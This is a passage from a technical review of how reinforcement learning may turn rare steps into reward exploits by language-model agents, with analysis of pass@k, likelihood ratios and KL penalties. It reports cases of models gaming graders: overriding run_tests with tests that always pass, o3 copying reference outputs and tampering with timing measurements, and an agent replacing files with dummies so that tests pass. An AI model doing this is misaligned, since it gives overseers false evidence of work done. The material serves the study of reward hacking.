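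The researchers then gave the base model and the trained model 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of both kinds, with up to five turns per attempt. As a control, they tested both models on 100 mathematics problems without the tool.

| Test | Solved by base model | Solved by trained model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
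| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

With one attempt at a bridge question, the trained model succeeded slightly less often than the base model (33.5% versus 36.3%). It moved ahead at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do. In single-turn mathematics, by contrast, other researchers found that base models catch up with trained ones when given enough attempts.

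The five bridge questions that the model answered correctly only after training fit the idea that reinforcement learning combines familiar steps. The base model typically found the linking fact but failed to turn it into the right second search. The trained model started with almost the same first search, then copied the linking name directly into the second.

However, five gains against one loss is weak evidence. If luck alone decided which model solved each of the six questions they differed on, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The two models also differed on six problems in the mathematics control, where training had no apparent effect. A version of the trained model from 150 steps earlier solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the base model. Pooling the two kinds of retrieval question gives ten gains and two losses, and luck would produce a split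 at least that uneven about 4% of the time. That is some evidence of a real improvement, although pooling results after seeing them makes it less convincing.

Even a real improvement doesn't necessarily mean that reinforcement learning expanded the set of questions the model can solve. A base model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. The confidence intervals that Zhai and colleagues report don't account for this, because their method treats a question with no successes as one the base model can never solve.

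The trained model's count of 81 solved bridge questions is also sensitive to chance. When the researchers simulated new sets of 64 attempts from the observed success rates, the average count was 77.2. A question solved in only one of the original 64 attempts goes unsolved in 37% of these simulations, so ten or more of the 81 were probably solved in only one or two attempts. The questions also required less composition than the design suggests, since the base model solved 67 of the 100 at least once with a single search.

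Comparing reinforcement learning with imitation gives a clearer result. The researchers trained a third model to copy correct search sequences for the same 200 training questions, and it solved 73 of the new bridge questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed one that the imitation model solved. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time.

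### More attempts and more turns

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four longer tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it. BFCL requires a series of calls to software tools, and InterCode-SQL requires database queries. The main experiments used GRPO with an outcome reward.

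The trained models stayed ahead of the base models on all four benchmarks as the number of attempts rose to 128. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with two other training algorithms, two other model families, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. This is much broader evidence than the six bridge questions whose results changed.

The lead depended on having enough turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

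| Task and full turn limit | Base, quarter of turns | Trained, quarter of turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

When limited to a quarter of the turns, the larger trained model did worse than its base model on all four tasks, scoring 31.5% on DeepCoder-MT compared with the base model's 42.8%. A low turn limit makes some FrozenLake and BFCL problems impossible, but any programming or database problem can be solved with a single correct submission. Training apparently taught the models to rely on later turns. An audit that stops an agent after a few turns could therefore miss exploits that the same agent would complete in a longer run.

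Training can reduce this reliance. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training, the models scored an average of 7.5 percentage points higher than ordinarily trained models when both had a quarter of the turns, and about the same when both had all of them.

The base model's test scores may understate the range of behaviour that training could reinforce, because sampling was more restricted in the tests. In training, the researchers sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. In the tests, they used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. For example, an unusual step might depend on one token with a probability of 0.1, when the usual alternative has a probability of 0.9. The lower temperature reduces 0.1 to about 0.025 and top-p then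 removes the token, so the base model could take that step during training but not in the tests.

### Starting from almost no successes

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, so they knew all of the models' training data. Each task required an agent to make a target item by combining materials according to fixed rules. Short tasks took up to five steps and long ones at least nine.

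A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of new short tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but none of the long ones. A model trained on short and medium tasks solved 2.7% of the long ones. Adding 5% of the available long examples to the training data raised this to 11.5%. As in the data-structure experiments of He and colleagues, training on single steps helped little with long sequences.

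Men and colleagues then applied GRPO to models already trained on mixtures of good and poor plans. One model succeeded in 0.9% of single attempts at long tasks, and GRPO on medium tasks raised this to 8.9%. Another model, initially trained on more poor plans, never succeeded at long tasks. GRPO on long tasks left it at zero, while GRPO on short tasks raised its success rate on long tasks to 0.3%. These results match the theory for an all-or-nothing reward.

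Men and colleagues don't count a higher pass@k on long tasks as evidence of a higher ceiling. They argue that a base model may already have learned the correct plans but produce them too rarely for ordinary sampling to find. Zhu and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with theirs, call a similar gain an extension of the base model's empirical capabilities, so here too the disagreement is partly about terminology.

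### Ordinary steps and better recovery

Zhu and colleagues compared single actions by the 4-billion-parameter model before and after training to find out where the gains came from. They took equal numbers of states from both models' attempts and sampled 16 next actions from each model in every state. In FrozenLake, they calculated each move's exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored each action by the share of tests that the submitted program passed.

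The trained model's actions were better than the base model's in only 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT states and 42.8% of the FrozenLake states, and their average quality was no higher. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. The DeepCoder-MT measure may undervalue useful steps, because a program that fails many tests can still reveal what to fix, but the FrozenLake result doesn't have this problem.

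The trained model did better when both models had to continue from a mistake. The researchers created these mistakes by inserting a bad move in FrozenLake or damaging the program in DeepCoder-MT.

| Measure after an error | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model's next action was better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Tasks completed by the trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Tasks completed by the base model | 38.6% | 22.9% |

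In another BFCL test, both models continued from 191 attempts that had just gone wrong. The trained model corrected the failed tool call on its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model. The trained model also tended to do worse at the start of an attempt and better towards the end, which helps explain why it needed more turns.

These results suggest that training can make a long chain more likely without improving each step. In the timing exploit, a badly keyed cache might make the function fail its tests. If the agent responds by removing the cache, it leaves the chain, but if it fixes the key, it can go on to fill the cache and save it. An agent that recovers better from mistakes can therefore reach the exploit by more routes, which are left out when we multiply the step probabilities along a single error-free path.

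An outcome reward apparently improved recovery from errors in these experiments, although the reward does not refer to errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) describes such rewards as only indirect guidance for recovery and proposes training it explicitly, by giving the agent hints and letting it resume from selected points in an attempt. Either approach could also help an agent persist with an exploit, because repairing a broken cache takes the same skill whether the cache speeds up the program for users or only improves its measured time.

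### What the likelihood ratio measures

Zhu and colleagues also used the models' probabilities to test whether the trained agent's attempts consisted of ordinary steps. On Terminal-Bench, they calculated the base model's surprisal for each action in nats (about 1.44 bits each). The average was 12.20 nats for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own, and the two distributions overlapped substantially.

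They then compared the two models' probabilities for every complete response in an attempt, including the reasoning. For an attempt $\tau$ with responses $r_1$ to $r_n$, each following a history $h_i$, the log-likelihood ratio is

$$\text{LLR}(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(r_i \mid h_i)}{P_{\text{base}}(r_i \mid h_i)}.$$

The log-probability ratio between the trained and base models reached about 228 nats for the trained model's successful attempts and 26 for the base model's. At 228 nats, the trained model was about $10^{99}$ times as likely as the base model to write the exact text of the attempt. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training made the model more reliable at joining plausible actions into long attempts, so it could succeed where the base model almost never would.

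The surprisals give this idea some support, but they differ more than they appear to. Although the paper calls them per-token values, its formula sums over all the tokens in an action. The difference of 1.95 nats therefore means that the base model is about seven times less likely to produce the exact text of the trained model's typical action than the text of one of its own. Over 30 actions, such differences would add up to 58 nats.

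The surprisals also cover only actions, while the ratio includes reasoning. If the trained model made an unusual decision in its reasoning, the commands that followed might still look ordinary. Zhai and colleagues found a hint of this in their search tasks, where the base model's average surprisal on the trained model's successful attempts was 0.73 nats per token for search queries and 1.12 for reasoning. But they don't give the same figures for the base model's own attempts, and reasoning may be less predictable than search queries in any model.

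A bigger problem is that the ratio concerns one exact text, whereas an agent can succeed in many ways. Let $S$ be the set of all successful attempts at a task. For any attempt in $S$,

$$\text{LLR}(\tau) = \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(S)}{P_{\text{base}}(S)} + \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(\tau \mid S)}{P_{\text{base}}(\tau \mid S)}.$$

The first term measures how much more often the trained model succeeds, and the second measures how much more likely it is, when it succeeds, to do so in this particular way. Averaged over the trained model's successes, the second term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the average log ratio can overstate the difference in success rates but not understate it. For example, if training raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, the first term would be only 1.4 of the 228 nats. The other 226.6 would come from differences in route, reasoning and wording.

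Small habits can produce large ratios in long attempts. Suppose training makes a model start 90% of its turns with a certain phrase, up from 10%, and changes nothing else. The model succeeds exactly as often as before, but the trained model's own text adds an average of 1.76 nats per turn to the log ratio, or 88 nats over 50 turns. When the text comes from the trained model, the expected contribution of every turn is zero or positive, so the ratio tends to grow with length.

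Zhu and colleagues partly controlled for length by pairing attempts at the same task whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The average ratio was still 185.9 nats higher for the trained model's attempts on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 higher on BFCL, so a simple difference in length can't explain the whole gap. But each model still wrote its own attempts, and any two models that behave differently would tend to show a gap in this direction, whether or not one succeeded more often.

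Another problem is that the figure of 26 nats for the base model's successes is too high for ordinary samples from that model. For such samples, the average ratio could not exceed the first term in the equation, so the trained model would have to succeed at least 200 billion times as often as the base model. The base model would then have no successes to score. The sampling settings are a likely cause, because the low temperature and top-p selected text with higher probability under the base model, and the trained model may give such text even higher probability. The same settings probably affected the 228 nats, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of a difference in success rates.

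The likelihood results therefore show that training greatly changed the distribution of whole attempts, while the actions remained fairly likely under the base model. They don't measure how often the base model would have succeeded in some other way.

### A measurement that would settle it

The missing measurement for the five gained bridge questions would take little compute. If the base model failed all 3,000 new attempts at a question, its success rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Testing all five questions would require 15,000 attempts, which should take less than an hour on one graphics processor, since Zhai and colleagues report running 32,000 in 30 to 60 minutes. The trained model would also need new attempts, because some of its successes may have been lucky.

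Measuring rarer events in longer tasks requires a more efficient method. In principle, researchers could estimate the base model's success rate by reweighting the trained model's attempts, as Yang and colleagues do with samples from their copy. But when log ratios run into the hundreds, a few attempts would dominate the estimate. Versions of the model saved throughout training would help, because researchers could estimate the ratio of success rates between each pair of neighbouring versions and multiply these ratios together. They would have to sample and score every version with the same settings.

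A low success rate would still not show that each step was ordinary for the base model. To test that, researchers could restore the environment at successive points in a successful attempt and let the base model continue from each one many times. A single large jump in its chance of success between one point and the next would point to one rare decision, like the plan to beat the timer. They should run the test with and without the trained model's earlier reasoning, because that text may contain the plan.

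Researchers could use the same procedure for an exploit, counting every route to it as a success. They would also need to repeat the training several times, since one run might find the exploit by luck.

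## Whether observed reward exploits arise this way

If a trained model uses the timing exploit in most of its attempts, that frequency alone doesn't show how the exploit arose. It may be an existing exploit, which the base model already produced occasionally and training made more frequent. It may depend on a rare idea, such as the plan to beat the timer, after which the base model would have taken the remaining steps fairly reliably. Or it may be an assembled chain, in which training made separate steps more common until they began to occur together. Only an assembled chain would be a case of training joining ordinary steps into an exploit the base model would almost never have produced.

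Three measurements would help to tell these origins apart.

| Measurement | Existing exploit | Rare idea | Assembled chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of the whole exploit before training | High enough to appear in an ordinary sample | Close to the rate of the idea | Too low for an ordinary sample |
| Rate of each step after the earlier ones, before training | Any pattern | One very low, the rest high | All moderate |
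| First complete exploit during training | Almost at once | Whenever the idea first comes up | After the steps or partial versions have become common |

An exploit can have more than one origin. If one attempt in a thousand adopts the plan to beat the timer, the exploit depends on an idea and also turns up in a sample of ten thousand attempts. Recording first appearances takes the most care. Researchers would have to keep every training attempt and score the first complete exploit with the version of the model that wrote it, because the step rates may have changed a great deal by the time the exploit appears.

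### Exploits that the model already produced

Where researchers have measured an exploit's starting rate, it has usually been high enough to show up in a few thousand attempts. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments with exploits that the company planted. In one, a model with about one billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a word the prompt didn't mention.

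| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Training steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The data don't include exploits rare enough to support Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is too rare for training to find and that rare ones only take longer. All six starting rates are whole-number counts out of 640, so "Tuesday" probably appeared in one of 640 stories. An exploit with a rate of one in a million would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in a run of 100 steps with 128 stories each.

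Most of the 325 runs by Deng and colleagues used a more realistic loophole. The prompt for each programming problem mentions that a function called run_tests will check the solution. If the model's program defines its own run_tests, the grader runs that version, so the model can earn full reward by writing a test that always passes. In an openly released version of this environment, Qwen3-4B used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of attempts before training. After 80 to 100 training steps, exploits outnumbered correct solutions in every run without a countermeasure, and the trained models used the exploit on about 79% of test problems.

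At a rate of 0.09% and 256 attempts per training step, an attempt of this kind would turn up about once every four steps even if the rate never rose, so training could reinforce the exploit almost from the start. A sample of ten thousand attempts would contain about nine, which puts the exploit within the base model's empirical support for a sample of that size.

How often a model must initially produce an exploit for reinforcement learning to amplify it depends on the training settings. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no junk answer took hold unless the model initially gave it in at least 1.9 rewarded responses per step. "Tuesday" and the run_tests exploit both spread from about a tenth of that rate. The learning rates in those runs were 70 to 100 times higher, which may explain much of the difference, because each rewarded attempt changes the model more.

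How soon an exploit takes over also depends on how easily the model can earn reward honestly. Lyu and colleagues saw exploits take hold only on hard problems, where few other answers earned a reward and an accepted junk answer received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received on easy ones. When Prime Intellect made the visible task nearly impossible, the hidden word spread to half the responses in 38 steps, compared with 58 to 77 steps when the model could still improve at the task. Deng and colleagues nearly doubled the average time before exploits took over by reordering the same training problems. An existing exploit can therefore spread late, so a late takeover is not evidence that training chained ordinary steps into a new one.

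The exploit that is most frequent at the start also doesn't always become the most common. In another environment that Deng and colleagues used, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a program only has to pass those to earn full reward. At first, wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common, and programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but the rarer kind came to dominate. Listing outputs works on any problem with visible examples, whereas a wrong program passes by luck, so what the model learns from being rewarded for listing outputs on one problem may carry over better to the next.

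Some exploits that seem new after reinforcement learning were already present at a low rate. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports how often models cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, after training on number puzzles with a loophole. Qwen3-8B cheated 3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 17% of the time after the reinforcement learning that followed. Amplification is enough to explain this rise because the model already used the exploit before reinforcement learning, though the paper suggests that reinforcement learning triggered the behaviour as well as amplifying it.

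### One idea and routine steps

A prompt can supply an idea that a model rarely produces unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to train exploits into Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8 and 14 billion parameter versions. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flawed grader. Some flaws were trivial, such as a grader that accepted any program containing a certain comment. Every problem included a hint from which the model could in principle infer the flaw.

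The researchers tried many versions of the training, including some that let the model revise its first attempt after feedback. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Even the slow rise in apparent exploits overstated this learning, because many of them were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

The group then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Asking made Qwen at least seven times as likely to use an exploit, so its low rate without the request was mostly due to not looking for one. That resembles the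 version of the timing exploit in which the plan is rare and the steps are easy.

The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that older systems usually found exploits by accident, whereas newer models often reason about the grading and cheat on purpose, sometimes in several steps. In one of its examples, the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster program for a graphics processor. The model decided at once to copy the reference program's answer, and it called this a "cheating route" in a code comment. That decision explains most of what it did next. It fixed a bug in its first attempt, kept revising the program and eventually tampered with the time measurements.

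Another example in the essay is harder to classify. During training, an OpenAI model had to repair a collection of programs until all their tests passed. After an error involving Pandas, a data-analysis library, it wrote a dummy version of the library. It then replaced 19 other files with dummies, and the tests passed. Programmers often write a dummy for a missing library, and each further error may have prompted the next replacement, which would make this an assembled chain. Or the model may have decided after the first success to replace everything that failed, in which case one idea produced the rest. The rates of the separate steps would help decide between these readings, but the essay doesn't include them.

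Transcripts like o3's are good evidence of how a trained model behaves, but weaker evidence of how training first produced that behaviour. A later EleutherAI study looked at the order of events during training, although it used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on some types of exploit, saved versions of the model as it trained, and tested them on other types. They then searched the reasoning before each successful exploit for words such as "cheat" and "bypass".

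| Saved version | Exploit rate | Exploits searched | Share with no such words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30% | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% |

Most of the early exploits came after ordinary reasoning that happened to lead to exploitative code, and explicit planning became usual only later. The search could have missed plans that were worded differently, and four exploits is a very small sample. Still, if the exploits had depended on a rare idea, we would expect the early ones to show it. If reinforcement learning follows the same order, a model may first exploit a grader by accident, earn a reward, and only later learn to do it deliberately. The plans in o3's transcript would then be a result of training and wouldn't show that the base model needed a rare idea.

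The same study also shows that giving the model an exploitative idea can make an exploit much more likely. The researchers trained a copy of the model to write exploits, then had the original model continue from the opening words of the copy's reasoning. Given five words, the earliest saved version produced an exploit 4.1% of the time, compared with about 0.03% without help. Given 100 words, it did so 18.6% of the time. These figures may overstate the effect somewhat, because the openings came from attempts in which the copy had succeeded, perhaps on easier problems. The model could evidently follow an exploitative idea, even though its own early exploits mostly began in another way.

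Training on a flawed reward may also teach the model what it needs to form such a plan. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) describe how a model trained on a flawed reward learns, before any exploit becomes visible, to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the reward function will accept it. They regard this ability as a precursor of reward hacking. A model that can make both judgements could notice where they differ. The idea for the exploit would then be rare in the base model but common by the time the exploit appears.

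Comparing finished models can't show how an exploit arose during training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on the same multi-step tasks with tools, and R1-Zero exploited them substantially more often. This links reinforcement learning with more exploits, but any of the three origins could explain the difference.

### Simple moves in hide-and-seek

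The best-documented candidate for an exploit chained from ordinary steps comes from simulated agents that used no language. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The agents could move, grab nearby objects and lock them in place. In each game of 240 time steps, the hiders earned a reward while they were all out of sight, and the seekers earned one while they could see a hider. No agent earned a reward for using objects.

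| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride it to the shelter |
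| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The researchers call the ride "box surfing". It works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so an agent that grabs the box under its feet and pushes moves the box too. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. They list surfing among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. Other agents ran away from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

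Nearly every part of box surfing had an ordinary use before the exploit appeared. Agents had carried boxes to build shelters and climbed ramps to enter them, and they grabbed objects in every game. One network controlled all the agents, so a seeker could use box-handling skills the network had learned as a hider. When the researchers gave each agent a separate network, the agents still reached all six stages but needed more games. That fits with skills being shared between roles, although a shared network also has more experience to learn from. Seekers probably earned some reward for imperfect rides too, because even a brief view of a hider earned reward. Existing skills and rewards for partial success are among the conditions that allow training to learn a long chain in stages.

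Surfing first appeared 270 million games after the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, but that gap doesn't measure how rare the chain was. Surfing was of little use before the hiders learned to lock the ramps, and they kept learning during those games. The agents learned the game from scratch, so they had no base model in the usual sense. The natural comparison would be a version saved just before surfing appeared. The paper doesn't report how often such a version took each step or completed the whole chain, so the most plausible explanation is that training chained ordinary steps together, but this isn't established.

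### Short exploits and long ones

Training often settles on a short exploit before it finds a longer one. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned small grid worlds into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. In one of these worlds, Boat Race, the designers want the agent to complete laps, and they reward it for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step onto one arrow tile, step back and repeat.

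For the two largest models, this loop earned a reward of about 22. Full laps would have earned roughly 50 under the same reward function, but training reinforced the loop before the models sampled a full lap. The researchers attribute this to the models' initial competence, which led them to the nearest reward. In another grid world, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the lock-in but didn't prevent it. A standard bonus for more varied output made no difference at a low setting and produced incoherent text at a high one.

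The loop is probably an exploit that the base models already produced sometimes before training. With four directions to choose from, even an agent that moved at random would make a given pair of moves one time in 16. All the base models scored near the floor, but we can't tell from an average score how many attempts included the loop. In Boat Race, the long chain was the honest solution, and training didn't find it even though it earned more than twice as much reward as the loop. Training could miss a long exploit in the same way if a shorter one earned enough reward.

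Long exploits may become more relevant when developers block short ones. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the junk answer that had taken hold in an earlier run with the same settings. A different junk answer took hold each time, only 10 training steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. If developers keep removing the easiest exploit, the remaining ones should tend to need more steps. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

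In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, several attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more, including one that attacked the grader through a script that runs when the software is built. Agents attempted exploits in 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, and these attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same tasks. None of the exploit attempts earned a reward. The benchmark therefore shows that agents will pursue long exploits, but not that reinforcement learning has reinforced one. It also doesn't report how often a base model would take the same steps.

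Changing how later rewards reinforce earlier steps can test whether an exploit needs training over several steps. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent only on each step's near-term results and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the long run. A later reward then can't reinforce an earlier step unless the overseer approves of that step. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way scored lower on the flawed reward but did better on the true measure of the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces part of that work, describes MONA's target as strategies whose steps are individually harmless but together produce an unintended result.

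These results are evidence that the exploits arose in ordinary training partly because rewards reinforced actions taken several steps earlier. They don't show that the exploits were assembled from ordinary steps. If one unusual first step reliably leads to the rest, the final reward also has to reinforce that step to make it common.

### Step rates and the rate of the whole

None of these studies measured, in the same base model, both how often each step of a naturally arising exploit follows the steps before it and how often the whole exploit occurs. The claim that reinforcement learning assembles exploits from ordinary steps therefore rests more on the theory and on experiments with useful skills than on any documented exploit by a language model.

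The closest measurement comes from EleutherAI's study of GPT-OSS. For each exploitative opening, the researchers calculated how likely the model was to write those exact words and how often an exploit followed. In the earliest saved version of the model, a five-word opening typically had a probability of about one in seven million, and an exploit followed 4.1% of the time. The researchers combined such figures over many openings and estimated an exploit rate of three in a billion. But the model produced two exploits in about 10,000 ordinary attempts. Averaged over the test problems, the measured rate was about 290 in a million, roughly 100,000 times the estimate.

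The estimate missed the openings that most often led to exploits. It used only openings from a model trained to cheat, but in most of the early exploits whose reasoning the group searched, the model never stated an intention to cheat. For later versions of the model, when exploits were common, the estimates were within a factor of about six of the measured rate.

The group also divided the exploits by type. Four types, generally more complicated than the others, never appeared in the first three versions it tested. The model made 64 attempts at each of 62 problems, so the average rate of these exploits was below about 0.08% in each version. The last version used them in 44% of attempts, although its training examples covered only other types. A rare exploit can thus become common without the model practising it. But the training consisted of worked examples of cheating, so the model may have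 learned a general tendency to look for loopholes, which would be a common idea rather than a newly assembled chain.

The records that Deng and colleagues kept of more than 19 million attempts, which they plan to release, would be an easy place to look for the first appearance of an exploit. So far, each attempt is labeled only as correct, hack or other. Someone could divide the hacks into steps, such as defining the test function and then weakening its checks, and find the first attempt in each run that contains them all. Restarting the base model after each step would then show how often it takes the next one. For the run_tests loophole, the results would probably show that the base model could already produce the exploit. A similar record from a long agent task, where the whole exploit never appears in a large sample from the base model, would be a much better test of whether training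 had joined the steps.

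## What a limit on departure from the base model rules out

Many training recipes penalize a model for drifting away from the base model. If the base model almost never carries out the timing exploit, it seems that a trained model that stays close to it will almost never do so either. The LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes a cautious version of this argument, suggesting that a model is less likely to adopt extreme and unexpected solutions when training changes its action probabilities as little as possible, unless similar solutions have already worked. One reader replied that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. We can judge between these views by calculating how much drift the exploit requires.

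### The price of a rare event

The KL divergence of a trained model from its base model is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{\tau} P_{\text{trained}}(\tau) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{base}}(\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over all trajectories $\tau$ and the result is in nats. The sum weights each trajectory by how often the trained model produces it, so making a rare behaviour common is expensive, while giving up a common one is cheap. A model can drop something that the base model does half the time for only 0.69 nats.

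Like surprisal, KL divergence adds up over steps. The divergence over a whole attempt is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories the trained model reaches. Tool outputs add nothing, because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which model took it.

Making an event of base probability $P$ certain costs at least $\log(1/P)$. For the timing exploit, that is 13.8 nats, or 2.3 nats for each of the six steps. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also gives the lowest cost of making the event happen in a fraction $\mu$ of attempts:

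$$\kappa(\mu) = \mu \log \frac{\mu}{P} + (1-\mu) \log \frac{1-\mu}{1-P}.$$

The table applies this formula to the timing exploit and spreads the cost over an attempt of 6,000 tokens.

| Share of attempts with the exploit | Lowest total cost (nats) | Average per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.00001 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 0.0023 |

An average divergence of only 0.0023 nats per token is enough to turn a one-in-a-million exploit into a certainty. Harmless changes of style can easily add more divergence than the exploit does. The habit in the earlier example, of starting most turns with a certain phrase, adds 1.76 nats per turn, so it exceeds the exploit's total after eight turns.

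Averaging the divergence over tasks hides even more. If one task in a thousand has the loophole, a model that always exploits it but otherwise behaves like the base model has an average divergence of only 0.014 nats per attempt.

A strict enough limit on divergence from the base model over each whole attempt would keep the exploit rare. If no task allowed more than 0.08 nats, the exploit could not occur in more than about 1% of attempts. But learning to solve tasks honestly also requires divergence. Raising an honest success rate from 10% to 50% takes at least 0.51 nats, and a limit that just allowed this would also allow the timing exploit in about 5% of attempts.

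### What a penalty favours

A penalty is softer than a hard limit. Training with one maximizes

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, \mathrm{KL},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model for this objective is

$$P^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z} \, P_{\text{base}}(\tau) \, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

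Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward for the trajectory, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. They compare this to Bayesian updating, in which the base model supplies the initial beliefs and the reward is the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same formula for agents' trajectories.

If the exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the formula multiplies the exploit's base odds by $e^{1/\beta}$.

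| $\beta$ | Odds of the exploit under the best model | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000007 | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.072 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 | 99.8% |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the exploit from rare to almost universal. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the training library open-instruct uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05. That value doesn't make exploits common in every task, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

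These odds describe what the objective favours, not what training will find, since the penalty doesn't help the model to sample its first success.

If an honest solution also earns some reward, the exploit becomes much less likely at the same $\beta$. Suppose half of the base model's attempts speed up the function honestly and earn 0.5, while the exploit still earns 1. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the odds of the exploit fall from 485 to 0.04. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.025 raises them to about 970. The penalty can keep a rare exploit less likely than the honest solution if the exploit's extra reward is smaller than $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times rarer the exploit is in the base model.

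If the exploit and the honest solution earn the same reward, the best model produces them in the same ratio as the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. An exploit that was 100,000 times rarer than honest success would stay 100,000 times rarer. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the best model approaches the base model restricted to its successful attempts. For pass-or-fail rewards, these results are a real argument that the penalty protects against rare exploits if honest success is reasonably common.

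Actual training may not preserve those proportions, because a network can't represent every distribution. Dymetman gives an example with three-token sequences that earn a reward if their first and last tokens match. The model chooses the last token based only on the one before it, so it can easily concentrate on one rewarded sequence but can't match the base model's proportions across all nine. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on just one of them. A larger network has fewer restrictions of this kind, so the example shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

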